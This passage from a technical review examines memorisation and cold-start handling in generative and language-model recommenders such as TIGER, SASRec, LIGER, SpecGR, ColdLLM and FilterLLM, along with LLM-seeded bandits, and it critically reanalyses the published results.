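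Shared tokens also limit personalisation. For any customer, two lanterns with the codes (4, 9, 3) and (4, 9, 21) have the same probabilities for their first two tokens, so only the last token can separate them. *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between the probabilities of items with shared tokens across 512 users. It was about 1.0 for items that differed only in the last token and above 0.8 for items that differed in the last two. If TIGER ranks one lantern above the other for Alice, it will probably do the same for Bob, even if their tastes differ.

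The proposed remedy adds a randomly chosen token before each code during training, so that the model can reach each item through several token sequences. It raised NDCG@10 by only 3.45% on average, so either this limitation reduces accuracy only slightly on these datasets or the remedy removes only part of it.

### Running both models

Since SASRec and TIGER succeed on different cases, Ding and colleagues combined their scores. A service can't know in advance whether a customer's next purchase will repeat a training pair, so they used SASRec's confidence as a guide. If s is the highest probability SASRec gives to any item, SASRec's share of the combined score is in effect

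weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−q(s − τ)))

The settings q and τ are chosen on validation data. With q = 5 and τ = 0.2, SASRec gets a weight of 0.88 when its top item has a probability of 0.6, and 0.32 when that probability is 0.05.

On sports products, the best single model scored 0.0253. Combining two models with the same weight for every customer scored 0.0291, and adjusting the weight for each customer scored 0.0296, so nearly all the gain comes from using two models. The fixed-weight combination scored 0.2684 on memorisation cases, close to SASRec's 0.2816, and 0.0180 on generalisation cases, level with TIGER.

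Adjusting the weight gave a statistically significant improvement on four of the seven datasets, but the effect was small and not quite what was intended. On sports products, SASRec's average weight was 0.459 in memorisation cases and 0.426 in generalisation cases, so the guide barely separated the two. The adjustment slightly improved generalisation and slightly reduced memorisation. A shop that can afford to run both models could start with a fixed weight.

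### What changes with a pretrained model

TIGER starts from random weights, so these results don't show how a pretrained language model behaves after fine-tuning. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that such a model depended on the shop's own sequences more than TIGER did, even though it already had general knowledge about products.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, on Amazon sports, toy and beauty products. The model generated either semantic IDs or IDs made of four keywords, such as "cycling, bicycle-parts, saddles, fixed-gear". The prompts also included item titles.

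The researchers measured one-hop memorisation, which is how often the model recommends items that directly followed any of the user's past items in training. In the camping shop, suppose sleeping bags directly followed tents three times in training and lanterns followed them twice, while gas canisters directly followed stoves four times. For the customer with a tent and a stove, the list of known successors is gas canister, sleeping bag and lantern, in order of frequency. Real lists include only the 50 most frequent successors. If two of the model's top five recommendations are on the list, its one-hop memorisation is 40% for this customer.

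Users are covered if their true next item is on the same list, and uncovered otherwise. The tent-and-stove customer is covered because lanterns directly followed tents. Ding and colleagues would not count this as memorisation, because they require the lantern to have directly followed the stove, the customer's last purchase.

Qwen had higher one-hop memorisation than TIGER on all three datasets and with both kinds of ID, and it also recommended more accurately. But its percentage gain in accuracy over TIGER was larger for covered users than for uncovered users in five of the six comparisons, and the overall trend held in comparisons of users whose next items were similarly popular. Llama and Phi models also had higher one-hop memorisation than TIGER on beauty products.

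Model size doesn't seem to cause the memorisation. Neither enlarging TIGER to 1.4 billion parameters nor using larger Qwen models consistently raised one-hop memorisation. Weight decay, a smaller model and shorter training all failed to reduce memorisation without making the recommendations worse. Low-rank adapters failed altogether, even with 13% as many parameters as the model, because 94% of the model's outputs were invalid. TALLRec could use adapters because it only had to answer "Yes" or "No", whereas a generative recommender has to learn the identifiers of thousands of items.

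### Do the two studies disagree?

Ding and colleagues found that a generative recommender memorises less than SASRec, while Kim and colleagues found that a language-model recommender memorises more than TIGER. Kim and colleagues therefore tested all three kinds of model with both measures, using data on toys and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The two findings are compatible, because by either measure SASRec depended most on known transitions, followed by the language model and then TIGER.

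The language model was the most accurate of the three for covered users, followed by SASRec and then TIGER. It was also the most accurate for uncovered users, even though it used more known transitions than TIGER, which came second. This comparison covers only one dataset and one small language model, but it is evidence against treating a high memorisation score as a fault in itself.

### Training on related items

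Kim and colleagues propose to help uncovered users by teaching the model more relations between items. Their method, IIRG, fine-tunes the model on three tasks at once: predicting the next item, listing the items that most often occur within five places of a given item in users' histories, and listing the five items with the most similar descriptions to it. For a stove, the list from users' histories might contain a lantern that customers usually buy two purchases later, and the list from descriptions might contain other stoves.

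These are the Recall@5 scores on the full catalogues:

| Model | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0217 | 0.0482 | 0.0373 |
| TIGER | 0.0267 | 0.0484 | 0.0492 |
| Qwen, semantic IDs | 0.0297 | 0.0549 | 0.0522 |
| Qwen, keyword IDs | 0.0337 | 0.0634 | 0.0606 |
| Qwen, keyword IDs, with IIRG | 0.0406 | 0.0780 | 0.0726 |

The extra tasks raised recall by 21% on average and lowered one-hop memorisation. Averaged over datasets and kinds of ID, accuracy rose by 40% for uncovered users and 16% for covered users. Covered users may still have gained more in absolute terms, because uncovered users probably start from a much lower level. With hypothetical starting values, a 40% rise from 0.010 adds 0.004, while a 16% rise from 0.200 adds 0.032.

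The gain depends on choosing the right neighbours. Training on random neighbours cut recall on toys from 0.0634 to 0.0539, so more training text alone doesn't help. Leaving direct successors out of the lists worsened results, which again suggests that known transitions are useful, but that the model mainly needs other relations in addition to them.

The method raised Recall@5 by 46% on MovieLens-1M but by only 1% on Yelp. SASRec had also generalised better than TIGER on Yelp, so relations that help with shop products may be less useful for local businesses. This may be because customers choose a restaurant partly by its location, and restaurants with similar descriptions can be in different places.

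Simple counting did well here too. Kim and colleagues took the five items most often bought with each of a user's last two purchases and ranked them by how often they came up. Recall@10 was 0.0464 on sports products, 0.0836 on toys and 0.0742 on beauty products, higher than TIGER's on all three datasets. IIRG, the fine-tuned language model, scored much higher, with 0.0585, 0.1097 and 0.1011, so it had learned more than these counts.

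### Does pretraining cause the memorisation?

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen-3.5-4B from random weights to see whether pretraining matters. On sports products, this version's one-hop memorisation was much lower than the pretrained model's and close to TIGER's. Both versions wrote valid item IDs 99% of the time, so invalid output can't explain the difference. The researchers report an association and don't claim that pretraining caused the difference.

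Alternatively, the randomly initialised copy may have learned less from the training data. Common successors are often good recommendations, so a weaker model may recommend fewer of them. *PLUM* (2025), a paper on large-scale generative recommendation, found that models starting from a pretrained language model had consistently higher recall than randomly initialised ones. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that understanding language or processing sequences in general carries over to recommendation. Accuracy can't fully explain memorisation, though, because IIRG improved accuracy while reducing memorisation. Comparing the two versions of Qwen after both had learned the training sequences equally well would help to settle this.

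A more basic problem is that the measure can't distinguish memorised sequences from general knowledge. A pretrained model could recommend gas to someone who bought a camping stove because its pretraining text covered stoves, but the measure would count this as memorisation if other customers had bought gas right after a stove. The random copy lacks that knowledge, so it would score lower even if both models had learned the same amount from the shop's sequences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records behaviour and can't show whether a model is recalling particular examples or has learned a recurring pattern.

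The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuned language models ignore what they learned in pretraining. A direct test would remove every case of gas following a stove from the fine-tuning data, retrain the model and check whether it still recommends gas after a stove. Ding and colleagues thought such tests would take too much computation on large recommendation datasets, because each one requires retraining the model. However, a few dozen well-chosen pairs could be tested in a single retraining run.

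## What gets new items recommended in practice?

A new item can go unrecommended because the retrieval step does not select it, a generative recommender never generates its code, or a conventional recommender has no trained vector for it. Smaller codebooks and written titles, described earlier, change how a model identifies items, but both reduce accuracy on known items. Other remedies change the steps around the model.

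### What retrieval leaves out

A reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives. If retrieval finds the true item for a share R of users, and the reranker then puts it in the top ten in a share S of those cases,

hit rate = R × S

Since S can't exceed 1, R is a ceiling.

Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems*, measured both steps with a catalogue of 49,157 films and 500 new users in each of three runs. An embedding model compared each user's short profile with the film descriptions and retrieved up to 1,000 films. A cross-encoder then reordered these films by processing the profile with one description at a time and outputting a score for each. This small language model had 22 million parameters and was trained to match web searches with passages, so the results are weak evidence about rerankers such as GPT-6-Sol.

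The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming one true film per user. With several, the ceiling would be higher.

| Candidates | Ceiling (R) | Hit rate at 10 | Share of the ceiling reached (S) | Hit rate from a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.109 | 0.025 | 23% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.309 | 0.008 | 3% | 0.003 |

The most-popular list had a hit rate of 0.268. A perfect reranker would have beaten that with 1,000 candidates but could not have matched it with 200. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii attribute most of the gap to retrieval, but with 1,000 candidates the cross-encoder failed to recommend the right item in 97% of the cases where retrieval had found it.

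The comparison with the popularity list is doubtful because the baselines probably chose from an easier candidate set. The paper reports the same recall within 200 items, 0.609, for the random, popularity and embedding baselines, but 200 films are only 0.4% of the catalogue, so a random list drawn from all of it should find only about 0.4% of the relevant films. The embedding baseline also scored 0.101, while the pipeline without its reranker, which retrieves films in the same way, scored 0.011.

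The ceiling can be much lower for new items. If SASRec picks the candidates, R is close to zero for new items and no reranker can help. At least one retrieval method therefore has to work from descriptions. Text embeddings can do that, but embedding search alone had a recall of only 0.109 within 200 films in this study. In a preliminary test, adding BM25 raised that to 0.234.

### Adding new items to a generated list

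After finding that TIGER almost never generates a new item's semantic ID, Yang and colleagues built a hybrid called LIGER. They trained it jointly to generate the next item's ID and to produce a vector close to the text embedding of that item's description. For each request, LIGER generates the IDs of 20 items, adds every new item in the catalogue, and ranks the combined list by the cosine similarity between the vector it produces and the embedding of each item's description.

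These are the Recall@10 scores. The last column, again a calculation, is the score for new items if LIGER had shuffled the combined list instead of ranking it:

| Dataset | Number of new items | Known: TIGER | Known: LIGER | New: TIGER | New: LIGER | New: shuffled list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 43 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| Sports | 81 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.099 |
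| Toys | 56 | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| Steam (games) | 400 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

LIGER's high scores for new beauty products come mainly from putting every new item on a short list. It seems to find these products more easily than known ones, but ordering the list at random would have found even more of them. The ranking still has some value, since a random order would ruin the results for known items. Yang and colleagues also report comparable results for new items when LIGER's vectors rank the whole catalogue, where a random ranking would score below 0.001.

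Unlike TIGER, LIGER has to store a text embedding for every item. It also has to score every new item at every request. Scoring 43 new products takes little compute, but a marketplace that adds a million a day would need a way to preselect which ones to score.

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generative Recommendation via Retrieval-based Speculation*, offer one. In their system, SpecGR, a model that compares embeddings proposes a batch of items, some of them new. TIGER doesn't have to write their codes. It only scores each proposed code by the average log-probability of its l tokens:

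score = (1/l) Σⱼ log P(cⱼ | history, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

For a new item, the average leaves out the final token, which only serves to separate items with otherwise identical codes. SpecGR accepts every item above a threshold and stops once it has enough. If it has too few, it takes another batch, limited to items whose codes start with tokens that TIGER scores highly.

In the toy-shop example, the marble run's two tokens had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.01. Their average log probability is −2.48, so a threshold of −1.6 would reject the marble run. If the second probability were 0.06, the average would be −1.59 and the marble run would pass, even though all four known toys would still be more probable. A new item no longer has to be among the results that beam search keeps, but TIGER must still give its code enough probability to pass the threshold.

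Ding, Hou and colleagues split their Amazon data by date, so that the right answer was a new item in 60% of the tests on computer games and 68% of those on phones and accessories. This is a much larger test of new items than LIGER's. These are the Recall@50 scores:

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Games: known | Games: new | Phones: known | Phones: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 13 | 0.147 | – | 0.073 | – |
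| TIGER with a fixed share of new items | 13 | 0.145 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| UniSRec | 3 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| Recformer | 234 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| SpecGR, proposals from UniSRec | 16 | 0.140 | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| SpecGR, proposals from TIGER's own encoder | 13 | 0.132 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.006 |

When SpecGR used TIGER's own encoder to propose items, its recall was 10% lower than TIGER's on known games and no lower on known phone products. Its recall on new games was still only a quarter of its recall on known games, and its recall on new phone products was about a twelfth of its recall on known ones.

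Recformer found the most new items in both categories but did much worse on known ones. The best method overall depends on the mix of new and known items. Recformer's overall score was slightly higher on games (0.074 against 0.073 for the better SpecGR version), while SpecGR's was higher on phones (0.028 against 0.024).

The scoring step seems to matter, since simply merging the rankings of TIGER and UniSRec gave an overall recall of 0.057 on games, well below SpecGR's. A looser threshold made SpecGR up to 1.8 times as fast as writing out full codes, but its accuracy on known items fell sharply when the threshold was below −1.6.

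### Looking up facts for the prompt

Another approach is to give the language model information it lacks about a new item. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. *Cold-Start Recommendation with Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ColdRAG, which finds the text by following links between items.

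A language model first rewrites each item's title, description, attributes and reviews as a short profile. It then extracts the people, genres and features in the profile, and the relations between them, to form a knowledge graph. In this graph, *Tomb Raider* has links to Lara Croft and to "action-adventure". When someone who owns *Tomb Raider* makes a request, the model scores the game's links and follows the highest-scoring ones. It may reach *Uncharted* through "action-adventure". The model then ranks the items it has reached, using a prompt that includes the supporting facts.

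Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that ColdRAG beat the best zero-shot methods on three public datasets. This is promising for a service with no interactions, but ColdRAG's item profiles draw on customer reviews, which a newly released product doesn't have. In Amazon's data, a review is itself an interaction, so a test that leaves the reviews in would give ColdRAG information it wouldn't have at a real launch.

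The model also fills gaps in thin descriptions with what it learned in training, which can only be guesswork for a game released later. Scoring links at every request adds language-model calls that an embedding search avoids.

### Inventing a new item's first customers

A language model can also generate synthetic interactions for a new item before any request arrives. In the toy shop, suppose the model predicts that Ana would give the marble run 4 stars and Ben would give it 2. The only vector that fits both ratings exactly is (1.5, 0.5), which is also the jigsaw's vector. The shop can then recommend the marble run with its ordinary, fast recommender.

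*Large Language Model Simulator for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes ColdLLM, which simulates user interactions with new items on a large shopping platform. An embedding search first narrows the platform's users to at most a few hundred. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B then predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether each would interact with the item, until 20 users have a "Yes". On the live platform, the simulated interactions change only the new item's vector, so they can't distort what the recommender has learned about users and existing items.

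The yes-or-no step takes up to eight seconds per item. With 24 data-centre GPUs, ColdLLM can process 8,640 new items an hour. Alibaba adds about a million new items a day, which would require about 116 such GPUs running around the clock.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FilterLLM*, replaced the separate questions with one run per item. FilterLLM has an output token for every user, and its input is just the item's description. If h is the model's vector for the description and z_u is the vector of user u's token, then

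p(u | item) = exp(h · z_u) / Σᵥ exp(h · z_v)

The method predicts users the way a language model predicts the next word, and the 20 most probable users become the simulated customers. A run takes 0.24 seconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for ColdLLM. The user vectors are initialized from a collaborative filtering model, so the method suits an established service with new items rather than a new service.

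These are the Recall@20 scores for academic articles and films, with LightGCN as the recommender that learns from the invented interactions. ALDI is an older method that converts an item's description directly into a vector:

| Method | Articles: new | Articles: known | Films: new | Films: known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALDI | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.036 | 0.340 |
| ColdLLM | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.104 | 0.380 |
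| FilterLLM | 0.398 | 0.339 | 0.160 | 0.381 |

Accuracy on known items did not fall, and with FilterLLM it rose. But the scores for new items are probably inflated. FilterLLM's overall recall on articles was 0.252, lower than its recall on either new or known articles alone. That is unlikely if all three scores came from the same ranked lists. More likely, the new articles were ranked only against one another. The test would then show that FilterLLM can match new articles with readers, but not that it can rank a new article above a known one.

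### What happened in live shops

Both systems also went through A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a service. ColdLLM's test ran for two weeks with 5% of users in each group, and counted only the first two hours after an item's release. FilterLLM's ran for two months at Alibaba. All the figures are for new items:

| Comparison | Clicks | Clicks per showing | Value of sales |
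|---|---|---|---|
| ColdLLM against a random baseline | +11.5% | +5.6% | +23.8% |
| ColdLLM against ALDI | +7.3% | +3.7% | +16.9% |
| FilterLLM against ALDI | +12.4% | +7.2% | +26.6% |
| FilterLLM against ColdLLM | +5.1% | +3.9% | +10.9% |

Random assignment makes this better evidence than any test on past data. But the developers are reporting on their own systems and give no margins of error, and a few expensive purchases can change the value of sales a lot. The figures also leave out sales of known items, so if customers bought a newly listed kettle instead of one the shop already sold, sales of new items would rise even though the shop gained nothing.

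The random baseline got about 90% as many clicks as ColdLLM. It probably gave new items random starting vectors. If so, most early clicks didn't depend on the starting vector.

The numbers in one deployment claim also don't match. Liu, Zhou and colleagues write that FilterLLM processed over a billion new items in two months, but a million a day would total only about 60 million. The billion may include older items that had never sold.

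### Do simulated customers carry over the model's biases?

Subbaraman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, used a general model, Llama 3.2 3B, without fine-tuning it. The prompt listed everything a customer had bought and two random new items, and Llama picked the one the customer would buy next. The researchers then trained a conventional recommender on the real purchases and these invented choices together. They simulated a fifth of the customers, chosen either at random or by a trained selection rule. These are the Recall@50 scores, in per cent:

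| Customers simulated | Beauty: new | Beauty: known | Sports: new | Sports: known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 5.55 | 1.15 | 5.53 |
| Random fifth | 2.18 | 4.89 | 2.60 | 5.13 |
| Fifth chosen by the rule | 2.65 | 4.69 | 3.17 | 5.03 |

The result for the random fifth is safer to rely on, because the researchers trained the selection rule to raise recall on the new items in the test set and then reported that same recall.

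Even with random selection, recall on new items more than doubled, but recall on known items fell by 12% for beauty and 7% for sports. If both scores stayed the same regardless of the mix of new and known items, the method would raise overall recall only when new items made up more than 37% of beauty purchases or 22% of sports purchases. ColdLLM limits the loss on known items on the live platform by updating only the new items' vectors.

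It is also unclear how much Llama's invented choices reflect customers' tastes. With random selection, recall on new beauty products rose by 110% for the customers Llama had simulated and by 107% for everyone else. For sports products, the increases were 217% and 155%. Subbaraman and colleagues suggest that the extra training moves the new items' vectors closer to users' vectors in general. If so, replacing Llama's choices with coin tosses might preserve much of the benefit, and this control would be easy to run.

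The researchers argue that a choice between two random new items limits popularity bias, because popular older items aren't among the options. They didn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. One of the two items may come from a famous brand, and models favoured real brands in the skincare experiment described earlier. In the EchoTrace simulation, interactions invented by GPT-4o also shifted recommendations towards popular items.

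Fine-tuning a language model on a service's own clicks, as in ColdLLM, might weaken the model's preference for famous brands, but those clicks also reflect what the service previously showed people. A shop could check for both problems by simulating customers for past launches and comparing them with the real first buyers, separately for known and unknown brands.

### Learning from the first real clicks

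Any starting guess matters less if the system soon gets real feedback. A bandit algorithm chooses what to show while it is still learning what people like, so it sometimes shows an item whose appeal is uncertain to collect feedback on it.

The Naver Webtoon system described earlier uses a bandit method called Thompson sampling to choose which reader comments to show. For each comment, it keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates, which starts wide and narrows with data. At each request, it draws a random value from each distribution and shows the ten comments with the highest values.

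The distribution is a beta distribution with two parameters. A language model's guess g counts as 40 imaginary showings:

a = 1 + 40g + clicks  b = 1 + 40(1 − g) + showings without a click

A guess that is too low does different harm from one that is too high. Suppose a new comment with a true click rate of 20% competes for one place with an old comment whose rate is known to be 15%. With no guess, a and b are both 1, and the new comment's first draw has an 85% probability of beating 15%. With a guess of 5%, a is 3 and b is 39, and the probability falls to about 4%. The better comment then rarely appears, so the system collects little of the data that would correct the guess.

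Now suppose the new comment's true rate is 5% and the guess is 60%. The system shows the comment nearly every time at first, and the average estimate takes about 190 showings to fall to 15%. Those showings are largely wasted, but they do correct the estimate.

At Webtoon, a low guess can last indefinitely because the system counts only the past seven days' clicks. It also keeps separate counts for eight groups of readers, divided by gender and age. The median comment is shown 12 times a week. If that figure covers all eight groups, each group sees the comment once or twice a week, so the guess keeps about 96% of the weight.

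Lee, Kang and colleagues compared three versions in their live test: no guess, a guess adjusted for how the comment might appeal to men or women, and a guess adjusted for how well it conveys what is distinctive about the comic. Guesses adjusted for gender appeal matched actual clicks best, and the effects differed substantially between groups of readers. The test of new comments was controlled, but an earlier step had already chosen the comics, so it isn't evidence that such guesses help new comics.

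In the worst case, misleading starting data can waste far more than 190 showings. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) analyses a different kind of bandit, which always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. With two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, such data can keep the better option from being shown for a number of rounds that grows like exp(1/Δ). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 22,000 rounds for a difference of 0.1 and 485 million for 0.05. The total loss is then much larger than if the algorithm had ignored the starting data. This is a constructed worst case, but click rates often differ by less than 0.05.

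Experiments also show that a language model's guesses can hurt performance. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds a model's predictions to the real observations, with a weight that depends on how reliable they are and shrinks as real data arrive. On news recommendation, a prompt written for the task cut regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice, by 19%. Despite the weighting, a generic prompt increased regret on both news recommendation and a mushroom-classification task.

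*Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) instead trains the bandit on data generated by a language model before the bandit serves real users. The paper credits the method's success partly to lower uncertainty at the start. This helps only if the synthetic users resemble the real ones. If they don't, the bandit starts with wrong estimates and low uncertainty, so it explores too little to correct them.

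A simple protection is to show every new item a minimum number of times, whatever the initial guess. For the underrated comment above, 40 guaranteed showings would yield about eight clicks and raise its average estimate from 7% to 13%. Its draws would then beat the old comment's 15% about 30% of the time instead of 4%, which is often enough for ordinary traffic to correct the rest of the error.
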